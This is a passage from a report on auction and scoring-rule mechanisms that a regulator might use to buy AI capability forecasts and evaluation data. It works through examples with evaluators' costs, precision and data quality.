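Independence is doubtful too. Evaluators rent computing power from the same few companies and test the same models, so a price cut would raise everyone's U at once. Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value an object at 10 or 100. A bidder with a value of 10 thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's value is also 10. A second-price auction earns 40 on average, or about 67 with a reserve of 100. The best auction earns 70, the object's entire value to the bidders, by attaching a side bet to every low bid. A bidder that bids 10 pays 30 if the other bids 100 and receives 15 if the other bids 10. On average, this bet breaks even for a bidder whose value really is 10 but loses money for one who bids 10 when its value is 100. I doubt many research organisations would enter an auction in which they might lose the contract and also owe money.

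The assumption that the buyer knows the distribution of costs fits worst with the rest of Braverman and Oshri's paper, whose selling point is that the buyer needs no assumptions about the evaluators' costs. Without a known distribution, truthful bidding and the second-best guarantee still hold, but the buyer can't choose the best reserve. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, show that a buyer with no idea of costs and only one seller can instead pay the seller a fixed share of what the purchase is worth to the buyer. In their main model, where the buyer chooses how much of a product to buy, the right share guarantees the buyer a fraction of the total gain available if costs were known, and no other mechanism guarantees a larger fraction. It lies between about 0.37 and 1, depending on how strongly the buyer's demand responds to price.

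Myerson also assumes that bidders already know what winning is worth to them. An evaluator may have to pay for pilot runs to find out. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) points out that the auction format affects how much bidders spend on learning this, and that they learn more when their chance of winning and their payment change sharply with what they learn.

Even if all of Myerson's conditions hold, his result covers only how best to sell a given object, and the regulator also chooses the object. It could pay the evaluators 90% of the value curve instead of all of it, and honest reports and truthful bids would still be best. B's highest acceptable fee would fall to 0.9 × $180,000 − $140,000 = $22,000, and A's to $19,000. B would win and pay $19,000. The regulator would keep that fee plus 10% of $180,000, for a total of $37,000 instead of $25,000.

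This works because a smaller share shrinks B's lead over A, but it also weakens the incentive to do research. At 85%, A outbids B by $16,000 to $13,000, and the regulator ends up with $22,000. If B could also run the cut-down version of its test for $30,000, with the same possible results as A's test, then at 90% it would make more from the cut-down test than from the full one, and the regulator would be back at $25,000. To choose the share well, the regulator would need to know the evaluators' costs, which the auction was meant to make unnecessary.

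Jun and Wolfstetter (2013), in *Security Bid Auctions for Agency Contracts*, analyse this trade-off for agents whose ability and effort are both hidden. In their cash auction, the winner keeps everything it produces and pays the second-highest bid, as in Braverman and Oshri's contract. This gives the strongest incentive to work but leaves the winner with the whole gap between its own value and the runner-up's. In their numerical example with two bidders, the buyer's expected profit is 0.633 from the cash auction and 0.662 with the best reserve price. The optimal mechanism yields 0.895, partly by setting output targets that depend on the ability the winner reports. A buyer of forecasts can't use such targets directly, because it makes no sense to require a posterior of 0.8.

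Older work on procurement supports the same conclusion. *Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986) finds that the best linear contract balances the winner's incentive to limit costs against more competitive bidding and the sharing of risk. *Competition for Agency Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) finds that more capable agents should keep a larger share of their extra output. Laffont and Tirole similarly find that a winner that announced a lower cost should bear a larger share of any cost overrun. These results suggest that the regulator should pay the full value curve only to the strongest evaluators. Braverman and Oshri's auction pays it to any winner, which is simple and requires no knowledge of costs but isn't generally the cheapest way to buy a forecast.

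### Why there is only one winner

A regulator making a big decision might want two forecasts, but this auction provides only one. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) designs an auction for datasets that also selects a single seller, and notes that many buyers would need several, for instance to guard against the biases of any one source.

But the value of a second report depends on the first. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call two pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close and neither tells you much alone.

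Suppose the errors in the evaluators' tests are independent of one another given the outcome. A's test is worth $60,000 by itself but adds only about $14,400 on average to the value of B's, less than its $35,000 cost. C's test is worth $20,000 alone, about $17,400 after A's and about $6,100 after B's. If the regulator gave full contracts to the two highest bidders at the third-highest bid, it would pay B and A an expected $220,000 for information worth $194,400. It would lose $25,600, compared with a $25,000 gain from hiring B alone. Real evaluators often use the same benchmarks and would make some of the same mistakes, so a second report could easily add less than these figures suggest.

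When evaluators' findings are complements, the regulator may end up hiring no one. Suppose the regulator's event requires that an agent be able to pass the test and that its developer put it on public sale, and that these are independent, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. One evaluator can find out for certain whether an agent can pass for $130,000, and another can find out for certain whether it will be sold for $90,000. Alone, these findings are worth $120,000 and $80,000 to the regulator, less than they cost, so neither evaluator has a reason to bid. Together, they would cost $220,000 and settle the question, which is worth $320,000 to the regulator. The two evaluators could bid as a team, but the auction would then have one fewer competing bidder.

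The regulator could also buy reports one at a time. After B reports, the regulator would publish the new probability, redraw the value curve around it and hold another auction. If B reports 0.05, neither of the other tests is worth its cost. If B reports 0.8, A's test is worth about $45,000 and C's about $23,000. Both tests are then worth more than they cost, and C, which came last in the original auction, wins because the difference between value and cost is larger for its test.

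This handles substitutes well, but when reports are complements, an evaluator would rather wait, because it isn't paid for making later reports more valuable. Chen and Waggoner prove a similar result for prediction markets, where traders earn money by moving a shared forecast closer to the truth. Traders rush to reveal their information when it is strongly substitutable and hold it back as long as possible when it is strongly complementary. Chen and Waggoner also show that a designer can't always avoid this by choosing a different decision problem in which the same information is substitutable.

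Choosing which reports to buy is hard even without considering incentives. Chen and Waggoner show that if the reports are substitutes, a fast algorithm can find a set within a budget worth at least 63% as much as the best set. In general, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best set's value.

Incentives make it harder still. Cacciamani and Castiglioni (2023), in *Online Information Acquisition*, study a buyer that hires several agents at once, and find that the best mechanism has to coordinate how hard they work. Each agent's best choice then depends on what the others do, and there may be more than one stable pattern of behaviour. They give an efficient algorithm for finding the best mechanism, but when the agents are unknown, their buyer learns about them by dealing with the same group repeatedly, which a regulator buying a single forecast can't do. Braverman and Oshri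 see little hope that a mechanism like theirs could do as well as having two of the best experts in-house, unless the buyer can assume something about how the experts' information is related, such as that it is independent.

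## Buying an estimate of a required precision

Braverman and Oshri's auction suits a buyer that can put a price on every possible forecast. Other buyers can't do that, but they know how precise an estimate must be for them to use it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues designed their 2008 mechanism for such a buyer, who gains nothing from an estimate below the required precision and nothing extra from one above it. *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates* (Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) extended the mechanism to evaluators that can't reach the required precision alone.

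Suppose the regulator now wants an estimate of a score instead of a probability. The score is the highest that any agent on public sale will have reached on the held-out test by 31 December 2027. The regulator's guidelines bar it from relying on an estimate with a standard error above 10 percentage points. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a standard error of 10 points means a precision of 1/100. If we call that one unit, the required precision, θ₀, is 1. Halving the standard error to 5 points would take four units.

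Papakonstantinou and colleagues assume that the evaluators' estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors, and that each further unit of precision costs at least as much as the one before. The cost is proportional to precision if an evaluator averages independent measurements of equal quality, since twice as many measurements give twice the precision. In the example, each unit of precision costs evaluator D $100,000 and evaluator E $150,000.

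### The two stages

The auction comes first, and the research and payment follow.

1. The buyer announces θ₀ and asks at least two evaluators for their cost curves, c(θ). It really needs only two numbers from each: the cost of reaching θ₀, and the slope of the curve there, c′(θ₀), which is the cost of a little more precision.
2. The evaluator with the lowest reported cost at θ₀ wins.
3. The buyer offers the winner a scoring rule whose scale and constant come from the second-lowest reported curve.
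4. The winner does as much research as it likes, then reports its estimate and the precision of that estimate.
5. The buyer pays once it knows the outcome. (A later version, for buyers that never learn the outcome, scores each evaluator against the others' combined estimate.)

To set the scale and constant, the buyer has to know how fast the expected score rises with precision. Take the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the logarithm of the density that the reported normal curve gives to the actual outcome. If the evaluator reports an estimate m with precision θ, and the outcome is x, the score is

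½ ln(θ/2π) − ½θ(x − m)².

The squared error averages 1/θ, so an honest evaluator expects a score of

S(θ) = ½ ln(θ/2π) − ½,

which has a slope of S′(θ) = 1/(2θ). More precision always raises the expected score, but by less and less.

The buyer pays a times the score plus b, so the evaluator expects a profit of aS(θ) + b − c(θ). It keeps adding precision until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost, at the point where aS′(θ) = c′(θ). For an evaluator with the cost curve c to stop at θ₀, the scale has to be

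a = c′(θ₀) / S′(θ₀).

For that evaluator to break even there, the constant has to be

b = c(θ₀) − aS(θ₀).

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already used this scaling for a buyer that knows the evaluator's costs.

In the example, D wins and the regulator calculates the contract from E's curve. This gives a scale of $300,000, and D's expected pay for delivering precision θ is

$150,000 × (1 + ln θ).

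### Why the winner does more than the buyer asked

Under that contract, E would deliver exactly one unit of precision and break even. D would deliver more because its costs are lower. At one unit, a little more precision would earn D $150,000 per unit and cost it $100,000 per unit. D would stop at 1.5 units, where its standard error is 8.2 points. It would spend $150,000 and expect to receive about $211,000.

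If D had stopped at one unit, it would have received $150,000 on average, so the regulator pays $61,000 more for precision that it can't use. The regulator can't just ask for less and count on D to overshoot, because it would have to predict the overshoot from D's bid, which would give D a reason to inflate the bid. If the regulator believed D's bid of $100,000 a unit, it would ask for two-thirds of a unit, and D would deliver exactly one and make a profit of about $41,000. By bidding $149,000 instead, D could get the regulator to ask for almost a full unit and raise its profit to about $60,000.

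D's pay also depends heavily on luck. With a precision of 1.5, it receives about $361,000 minus $2,250 times the square of its error in points. It receives $136,000 if its error is 10 points, but owes $539,000 if its error is 20 points. D has about a 12% chance of owing the regulator money. The regulator can't prevent this by raising b until no payment is negative, because some evaluators would then gain by misreporting their costs.

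Unwanted precision is a problem only because the regulator can't see how much work D does. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* describes an auction in which the buyer can count the samples it gets and, in the simplest version, knows how informative each one is. The buyer puts a weight, w, on the variance of its estimate, rather than fixing a required precision, and minimises w/θ plus what it pays. If the second-lowest price per unit of precision is s, it orders √(w/s) units from the cheapest seller and pays s for each. With s at $150,000, the regulator would order one unit from D if w were $150,000, and two units, for $300,000, if w were $600,000. D couldn't deliver more than the regulator ordered. This buyer gets more precision when the price is lower, whereas a regulator with a fixed θ₀ requires the same precision at any price.

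### Which scoring rule to use

Any strictly proper rule works if the expected score rises with precision at a decreasing rate, but the choice affects how far the winner exceeds the required precision. The expected score rises with the logarithm of precision under the logarithmic rule, with its fourth root under the spherical rule, and with its square root under the quadratic rule. (The spherical rule divides the reported curve's density at the outcome by a measure of how concentrated the curve is.) The more slowly these gains shrink as precision rises, the longer D profits from further work.

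Papakonstantinou and colleagues also consider a family of rules with a parameter k between 1 and 3. Setting k = 2 gives the quadratic rule, and as k approaches 1, the expected payment approaches that of the logarithmic rule. Here is how the rules compare when D wins and E is the runner-up:

| Rule | Precision delivered | Standard error | Expected pay | D's expected profit | Lowest possible payment |
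|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.50 | 8.2 points | $211,000 | $61,000 | No limit |
| Parametric, k = 1.2 | 1.57 | 8.0 points | $219,000 | $62,000 | −$1,664,000 |
| Spherical | 1.72 | 7.6 points | $237,000 | $65,000 | −$450,000 |
| Quadratic | 2.25 | 6.7 points | $300,000 | $75,000 | −$600,000 |

(The 2011 formula for expected pay under the parametric rule has a misprinted exponent. As printed, it would give $212,000 here, but it would also contradict the quadratic result at k = 2.)

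The scoring rules differ less in average payment when more evaluators compete. Papakonstantinou and colleagues simulated the auction with 2 to 20 evaluators, a million times for each number. They drew each evaluator's cost per unit uniformly at random between 1 and 2, and set θ₀ at 1. The average payment fell as the number of evaluators grew. The logarithmic rule was always the cheapest and the quadratic rule always the most expensive. If a cost of 1 stands for $100,000, the formulas give these average payments for 2 and 20 evaluators.

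| Average | 2 evaluators | 20 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of reaching θ₀ | $133,000 | $105,000 |
| Second-lowest cost | $167,000 | $110,000 |
| Payment, logarithmic rule | $206,000 | $114,000 |
| Payment, spherical rule | $222,000 | $116,000 |
| Payment, quadratic rule | $262,000 | $120,000 |

The buyer pays the difference between the lowest and second-lowest costs because it doesn't know the bidders' costs. Anything it pays above the second-lowest cost is for precision it didn't ask for. With two bidders, this extra amount is $39,000 under the logarithmic rule and $95,000 under the quadratic one. With twenty, it is at most about $10,000 under either rule, so the choice of rule matters mainly to a buyer that can attract only a few bidders, which may well be the case for a buyer of AI forecasts.

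The logarithmic rule also gave the least variable payments in the simulations, but it puts no limit on what an unlucky evaluator might owe, so Papakonstantinou and colleagues preferred the spherical rule in 2008. Three years later, they switched to the parametric rule with k = 1.2, a value they describe as somewhat arbitrary. This rule costs almost as little as the logarithmic rule and limits the evaluator's debt. In the example, it costs $18,000 less on average than the spherical rule, but the evaluator could owe almost $1.7 million, nearly four times the worst case under the spherical rule. For a small research organisation, the spherical rule looks like the better compromise.

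A buyer that can't take money from the evaluator needs a different rule. The best rule depends on both the limits on payments and the buyer's aim, as Liu and Saona note in their survey. Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, studies a buyer with a fixed budget who wants as much precision as possible and has no use for leftover money. With normally distributed errors, an optimal rule is to pay the whole budget if the estimate falls within a set distance of the outcome, and nothing otherwise. This holds whatever the evaluator's cost curve and attitude to risk, although the best distance depends on the costs.

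If the regulator knew D's costs, the smallest prize that would get one unit of precision from D would be about $413,000, paid if D's estimate was within 10 points of the outcome. D would win it 68% of the time and receive $282,000 on average. A regulator that knew D's costs and could also use negative payments could get the same precision for an average of $100,000. Wu's contract is for a single evaluator, so the buyer would still need a way to choose one.

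### Why evaluators report their costs honestly

The winner's own bid doesn't affect its contract, as in any second-price auction, but an evaluator could still lie in order to win or lose. Whether such a lie is profitable depends on how expected pay changes with precision. The curve of expected pay against precision touches the runner-up's cost curve at θ₀ and never rises above it, because expected pay flattens out as precision increases, while the cost curve is straight or bends upwards.

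If E underbids to beat D, D becomes the runner-up and the regulator calculates the contract from D's curve. E's costs are above that curve at every precision, while its expected pay is never above it, so E loses money however much research it does. If D instead overbids and loses, it gives up a profit of at least $50,000, the difference between the two bidders' costs at θ₀, which it could have earned by bidding honestly and delivering exactly that precision. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy for both.

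Truthful reporting is only weakly dominant, however, so a bidder can sometimes lie without losing money. The slope that the runner-up reports sets the scale of the winner's contract, in which the runner-up has no stake. If E reports its true cost of $150,000 at θ₀ but claims that further precision would cost it $300,000 a unit, it still loses the auction. Under the logarithmic rule, D then delivers three units of precision instead of one and a half, and the regulator's average payment rises from $211,000 to $480,000. D's expected profit almost triples, to $180,000, which it could share with E. Papakonstantinou and colleagues leave collusion to future work and discuss it only for groups of evaluators hired together.

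### When cost curves cross

The argument for honest bidding requires that an evaluator that is cheaper at θ₀ is also cheaper at every other precision, which may not be true. A small team might produce a rough estimate cheaply but struggle to produce a precise one, while a laboratory with automated tests can increase precision easily. The following example is original to this report.

Suppose an estimate of precision θ costs the team, J, $100,000 × θ² and the laboratory, L, $110,000 × θ. J is cheaper up to a precision of 1.1, and L is cheaper beyond that. At θ₀ = 1, J's cost is $100,000 and L's is $110,000, so L loses the auction if both are honest.

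Now let L bid $90,000. It wins, and the regulator calculates the contract from J's curve, which is steep at θ₀. Under the logarithmic rule, L expects to receive

$100,000 × (1 + 2 ln θ).

L would lose $10,000 by delivering one unit of precision, but it can deliver more. Its best choice is a precision of 1.82, which costs it $200,000 and earns about $220,000, so L gains about $20,000 by lying.

The mechanism fails even when bids are honest. If J wins with an honest bid, its contract is based on L's flatter curve, and J expects to receive $110,000 × (1 + ln θ). The last part of the work needed to reach θ₀ would cost J more than it would add to that payment, so J stops at a precision of 0.74, with a standard error of 11.6 points. The regulator pays $77,000 on average for an estimate it can't use under its own guidelines.

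In 2008, Papakonstantinou and colleagues assumed only that the cost curves don't cross. That isn't quite enough, because a curve that lies below another everywhere can still be steeper at θ₀, and then the winner again stops short of θ₀. Their 2011 paper also assumes that the slopes are in the same order as the costs.

It also concludes, correctly, that honest bidding fails when the curves cross, but its proof identifies the wrong evaluator as having a reason to lie. The evaluator with that reason is one that would lose by bidding honestly, like L. The paper argues instead that an honest winner might get a contract based on a curve that is below its own at high precisions, and would then be better off losing. But that winner can always deliver exactly θ₀, where the contract pays at least what the work costs, so winning never forces it to take an expected loss.

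Evaluators in Braverman and Oshri's auction bid their net research value, so it doesn't matter who is cheapest at a chosen precision, and their cost curves can cross any number of times.

### Hiring several evaluators

So far we have assumed that every evaluator can reach any precision if paid enough. In practice, an evaluator's precision might be limited because it has access to only a few models or limited computing power. *Mechanism Design for Eliciting Probabilistic Estimates from Multiple Suppliers with Unknown Costs* (Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) covers the case where each evaluator has a maximum precision that only it knows, and the buyer combines several estimates to reach θ₀. If the errors are independent, the buyer can average the estimates, weighting each by its precision, and the precision of the average is the sum of the individual precisions.

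The buyer collects cost curves from all evaluators and shortlists a chosen number of the cheapest. The lowest cost curve left off the shortlist sets the price for everyone on it. The buyer then goes through the shortlist in random order, asking each evaluator for its maximum precision and commissioning an estimate of that precision, until the total precision reaches θ₀.

Suppose four evaluators have costs of $100,000, $120,000, $150,000 and $160,000 per unit of precision. The regulator shortlists the first three, whose maximum precisions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 units. It needs all three to reach a combined precision of at least one unit, and pays each an average of $160,000 per unit, or $192,000 in total. Their combined precision is 1.2 units, which gives a standard error of 9.1 points.

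No evaluator overshoots in this version, because the buyer recalculates each contract for the maximum precision that the evaluator reports. An evaluator's expected profit is the gap between the price-setting cost curve and its own. This gap widens with precision, so each evaluator does best by reporting its true maximum and delivering it.

Several details that look like administration turn out to be necessary for honesty.

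- The buyer has to pay the evaluators even if the whole shortlist falls short of θ₀. Otherwise they would exaggerate their maximum precisions to make sure of being paid.
- The buyer can't give evaluators that miss the shortlist another chance. If it did, they could overbid at first and come back at a higher price.
- The order has to be random. If the buyer started with the cheapest, evaluators could change their place in the queue by changing their bids.

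Choosing the length of the shortlist means trading off price against the chance of reaching θ₀. Papakonstantinou and colleagues simulated seven evaluators with costs again between 1 and 2, maximum precisions between 0 and 1, and a required precision of 1.7. The same assumptions give these averages, with a cost of 1 again representing $100,000.

| Evaluators on the shortlist | Chance of reaching the required precision | Average price per unit | Average total payment |
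|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | $150,000 | $222,000 |
| 4 | 69% | $163,000 | $293,000 |
| 5 | 89% | $175,000 | $342,000 |
| 6 | 97% | $188,000 | $377,000 |

The shortlist can't include all seven evaluators, because at least one must be left off to set the price. The buyer could split the evaluators into groups and shortlist some from each, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues prove that a single group is cheapest when costs are proportional to precision and the simulation's other assumptions hold. For example, choosing two from a group of four and two from a group of three gives an average price of about $168,000 a unit, compared with $163,000 for choosing four from all seven.

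The mechanism doesn't always hire the best combination of evaluators. Earlier work had shown that when the value of one evaluator's information depends on what the others know, no standard mechanism can guarantee the best combination and also keep every evaluator honest. Papakonstantinou and colleagues choose to keep evaluators honest and accept some waste. In the four-evaluator example, the regulator might commission the most expensive estimate on the shortlist before a cheaper one, because the order is random.

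The assumption of independent errors is probably the weakest part of this version for AI forecasts, since evaluators share benchmarks and are all guessing at the same future rate of progress. Suppose two evaluators each deliver half a unit of precision, a standard error of about 14 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a standard error of 10 points and meets the regulator's standard. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the standard error of the average rises to 12.2 points. The regulator would pay the same amount on average in both cases, because it scores each estimate separately against the outcome and couldn't tell from a single outcome that the combined estimate was too imprecise.

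## Checking claimed quality against the delivered data

An evaluator paid by a scoring rule has to wait until the outcome is known, which in the regulator's case is the end of 2027. If the regulator buys test results instead of a forecast, it can check them on delivery and pay straight away. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, by Hu, Wainwright and Bates, designs an auction for this kind of purchase.

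### The price of information

Suppose the regulator wants to know the best current agent's success rate on software projects like those in its held-out test. It buys runs, each of which is one attempt at one project and either succeeds or fails. The average of n runs has an expected squared error of V/n, where V is the variance of a single run, so the regulator learns more from each run when V is lower.

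Two new evaluators, A and B, want the job. A writes a new project for every run, while B saves money by making four near-identical versions of each project. Suppose the agent's chance of success on a new project is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and is the same for all four versions of one of B's projects. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance then splits into 1/12 from the choice of project and 1/6 from luck in the run. V is therefore 1/12 + 1/6 = 0.25 for A. For B, V is 4/12 + 1/6 = 0.5, since the 1/12 counts four times because all four versions share the same chance of success.

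The buyer gives each bidder a score, which is its price per run times V. A asks $40, for a score of 10, and B asks $25, for a score of 12.5. The lowest score wins, so A gets the job despite its higher price. If s₂ is the second-lowest score, the winner's terms are

price per run = s₂ / V,
number of runs = √w × V / √s₂.

With w, the buyer's weight on accuracy, at $8,000,000, being wrong by 5 percentage points costs the regulator $8,000,000 × 0.05² = $20,000.

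A therefore sells 200 runs at $50 each, for $10,000, and makes a profit of $2,000. The estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, which costs the regulator another $10,000 on average, so its total loss is $20,000. If the regulator had known A's costs, it could have bought 224 runs at $40 each, for a total loss of $17,889. It would lose the same $20,000 if it bought from B at B's true cost. Similarly, Braverman and Oshri's buyer does as well as it would with the second-best expert in-house.

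If the buyer knows each V, bidding one's true cost is a dominant strategy, as in other second-price auctions.

V also depends on what the regulator wants to know. The US standards agency NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the regulator cared only about the particular projects delivered, differences between projects would not count as error, so V would be 1/6 for both evaluators and B would win on price. Random variation between runs would still count. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of several agent set-ups ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, and an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

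### Why evaluators would exaggerate

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows V. If it has to ask the evaluators, both have a reason to understate it. The winner's claim doesn't affect the total payment, √(w × s₂), but a lower claimed V means fewer runs, so an evaluator that exaggerates the quality of its data does less work for the same money.

| What happens | Runs | Payment | Winner's profit | Regulator's total loss |
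|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest, A wins | 200 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| A claims V = 0.125 | 100 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| B claims V = 0.25 and wins | 224 | $8,944 | $3,354 | $26,833 |

Hu and colleagues add a test of the winner's claim. After delivery, the buyer estimates V from the data. If the estimate is higher than the claim, the contract is void, so the buyer pays nothing and the evaluator bears the cost of the work.

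If the buyer could measure V perfectly, an evaluator's dominant strategy would be to report both cost and quality honestly. An evaluator that claimed too low a V would never get paid, and one that claimed too high a V would have to deliver more runs for the same total payment.

Real estimates are noisy, though, and a strict test would fail an honest evaluator about half the time, because that is how often a sample variance exceeds the true variance. An honest A would therefore expect to earn 0.5 × $10,000 − $8,000 = −$3,000 and would not take part. In general, an honest evaluator should take part only if its chance of passing is at least its own score divided by the lowest rival score, which is 80% for A.

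The remedy is to allow a margin of error, so that an honest evaluator fails only about 5% of the time. A's expected profit is then $1,500. Even a lenient test deters large lies, because failing is expensive. A would earn more by falsely claiming 0.125 than by being honest only if the claim passed more than 55% of the time. B would lose money by claiming 0.25 unless that claim passed at least 62.5% of the time.

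### What the theorem guarantees

When the test is noisy, an evaluator may not maximize its profit by bidding with exact honesty, but Hu and colleagues prove that a nearly honest bid is almost as profitable as any other. The evaluator claims a V slightly above the true one, so that it is less likely to fail the test, and raises its price slightly to cover the remaining risk. With this bid, it doesn't lose money on average, whatever its rivals bid. As the number of samples grows, both adjustments shrink to zero, and so does the most it could gain by bidding differently, measured as a share of the contract. The buyer's loss approaches what it would be if the buyer knew every V.

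The result requires the buyer's estimate of V to converge to its true value as the sample grows, and both V and the evaluator's cost to be below the maximums the auction allows.

The guarantee improves slowly because, in well-behaved cases, the bound on the adjustments shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n). To order 2,000 runs instead of 200, the regulator would need a w a hundred times as large, because the quantity rises only with the square root of w. The bound would fall by a factor of about 2.6, but the contract would be ten times as large, so the most an evaluator might gain in dollars by departing from near-honesty would rise almost fourfold. Although that gain would be a smaller share of the contract, "asymptotically truthful" does not mean that an evaluator has nothing to gain from misreporting.

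### A simulation with human labels

Hu and colleagues simulated the auction with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains 511,400 human judgements of what 10,000 small images show, or about 50 per image. The simulated buyer has an image classifier and wants to know the average probability that it agrees with a randomly chosen person. The classifier gives the most common human answer four-fifths of the time and a random different answer otherwise.

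Ten sellers offer labelled images at costs between 0.001 and 0.01 per image. Each provides the equivalent of 2 to 10 independent human labels per image. The buyer can count the labels but can't see whether a seller has reused some or hired people who make the same mistakes. Sellers therefore report their effective number of independent labels, and the buyer converts this to V using 200 public images.

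The researchers then followed one seller, with a cost of 0.0015, and assumed the others were honest. They calculated the seller's expected profit from claiming between 2 and 10 labels, with w at 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000.

- With no test, the seller did best by exaggerating as much as possible.
- With a strict test, it did best by claiming much less than the truth.
- With a lenient test, it did best by claiming slightly less than the truth.

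Under both tests, the best claim moved closer to the truth as w rose, and faster under the lenient one. Many more types of seller were also willing to take part under the lenient test.

These orders are much larger than the regulator's. By the simulation's figures, a typical winner would label roughly 800 images at the lowest w and 8,000 at the highest, compared with A's 200 runs. The incentive to lie was probably also small. Because the classifier is deliberately wrong on a fifth of the images, V would be 0.16 even if people never disagreed, and extra labels would not reduce it. A second simulation, with normally distributed data, used minimum orders of about 15, 50 and 158 samples. In that simulation, bidders exaggerated slightly under the lenient test and were too cautious under the strict one, and both effects again shrank as w grew.

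### What the delivered data can reveal

To catch B, the regulator has to notice that B's projects overlap. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of related questions whose scores tend to rise and fall together. On three language-model tests, this error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring these ratios puts V at 1.2 to 9.3 times what it would have been with unrelated questions, so B's factor of two is realistic.

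But the calculation requires the regulator to know which projects are related. If B presents all its versions as separate projects, the regulator sees only a list of successes and failures, with an apparent variance of about 0.25, and B passes. More runs wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge on the wrong number. The regulator therefore needs the projects themselves as well as the scores. Even then, 200 runs may be too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error formulas, including the clustered one, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

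Evaluators may also overstate their quality unintentionally, particularly if they use AI models to grade the runs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine made so many of the same mistakes that they were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate but equivalent to only 1.4.

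A test based on variance is especially likely to miss mistakes that judges share, because they look like agreement. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. A buyer that looked only at disagreement would have counted those items among the best data in the set. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find such errors, so the buyer would have to obtain some reliable labels of its own.

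Bias can also come from the projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. For example, some of its automatic checks reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. Suppose the checks on 30% of A's projects reject every solution, and the agent would complete half of all A's projects if the checks worked. The agent's measured success rate would be 35% instead of 50%. The variance would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23, making the test easier for A to pass. But the 15-point error would cost the regulator $180,000, eighteen times the cost of the sampling error it is paying to reduce.

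A model's score can be too high if it saw the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested had seen some of the tasks in training and could reproduce their official solutions or exact problem details. The score can be too low if the evaluator makes little effort to get the best out of an agent.

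The regulator could detect widespread faults by inspecting a few projects at random. If 30% were broken, a sample of ten would include at least one broken project 97% of the time. Recognising a broken project takes skill, though. OpenAI had five experienced engineers review each suspect task, and they still disagreed about some. I would fund such inspections before refining the variance test.

### What the evaluator can still choose

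Hu and colleagues treat the quality of each seller's data as fixed. Their auction selects the seller with the best data for the money but gives sellers no reason to improve their data. In practice, A could win with an honest claim of 0.25 and then switch to B's method. That would save A $3,000, so A would gain unless the switch cut its chance of passing by more than 30 percentage points. The test might well deter A from switching, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

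A's 200 runs also measure only present performance, so someone still has to make the forecast for the end of 2027. The regulator could publish the data and then auction a forecasting contract, so that evaluators wouldn't each have to pay to collect the same evidence. But the regulator would again have to base payment for the forecast on how accurate it turns out to be.

### When bidders don't know their own quality

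An evaluator that hasn't yet written its projects may not know its V when it bids. *Multi-dimensional procurement auction under uncertain and asymmetric information* (Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft, 2017) presents an auction for suppliers that have to do research to predict the quality of their own work.

1. The buyer announces how precise the quality estimates should be.
2. Each bidder does its research and reports its expected quality, the precision of that estimate, and its production cost.
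3. The winner is the bidder whose reported quality is worth most to the buyer after subtracting its reported cost. This difference is its score.
4. The buyer makes a first payment equal to the value of the reported quality minus the runner-up's score.
5. The winner does the work. Once the buyer has seen the actual quality, it makes a second payment, which may be negative.

On average, the second payment cancels the first and replaces it with the value of the actual quality minus the runner-up's score. It also includes a scoring-rule payment for the research and a bonus or penalty for accuracy.

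In the paper's example, three firms bid to build a website. They offer qualities of 9, 4 and 16, which are worth 175, 125 and 225 to the buyer, at costs of 72.9, 16 and 224. Their scores are 102.1, 109 and 1, so the second firm wins, despite offering the lowest quality, and receives a first payment of 22.9. It delivers a quality of 4.2. By the paper's formula, its second payment is about 13.8 (the paper prints 14.73), for a total of 36.7. Of this, 25.4 is for the work, 11.0 is a bonus for predicting better than the buyer had asked, and 0.3 is for the research.

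This is gentler than voiding the contract, since a small miss leads to a small deduction. But the guarantee is weaker, because honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy, meaning it is a bidder's best choice if the others are honest. The buyer also has to observe the final quality exactly, whereas the buyer in Hu and colleagues' setting can only estimate it.

Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft's accuracy bonus gives the winner a reason to produce more precision than requested, although they conclude that the winner will produce exactly the requested amount. The scoring rule alone makes the requested precision the most profitable, and the bonus adds a further reward for precision. If the website firm were sure of winning, it could earn more than 11 per unit for a small increase in precision, at a cost of 0.16 per unit.

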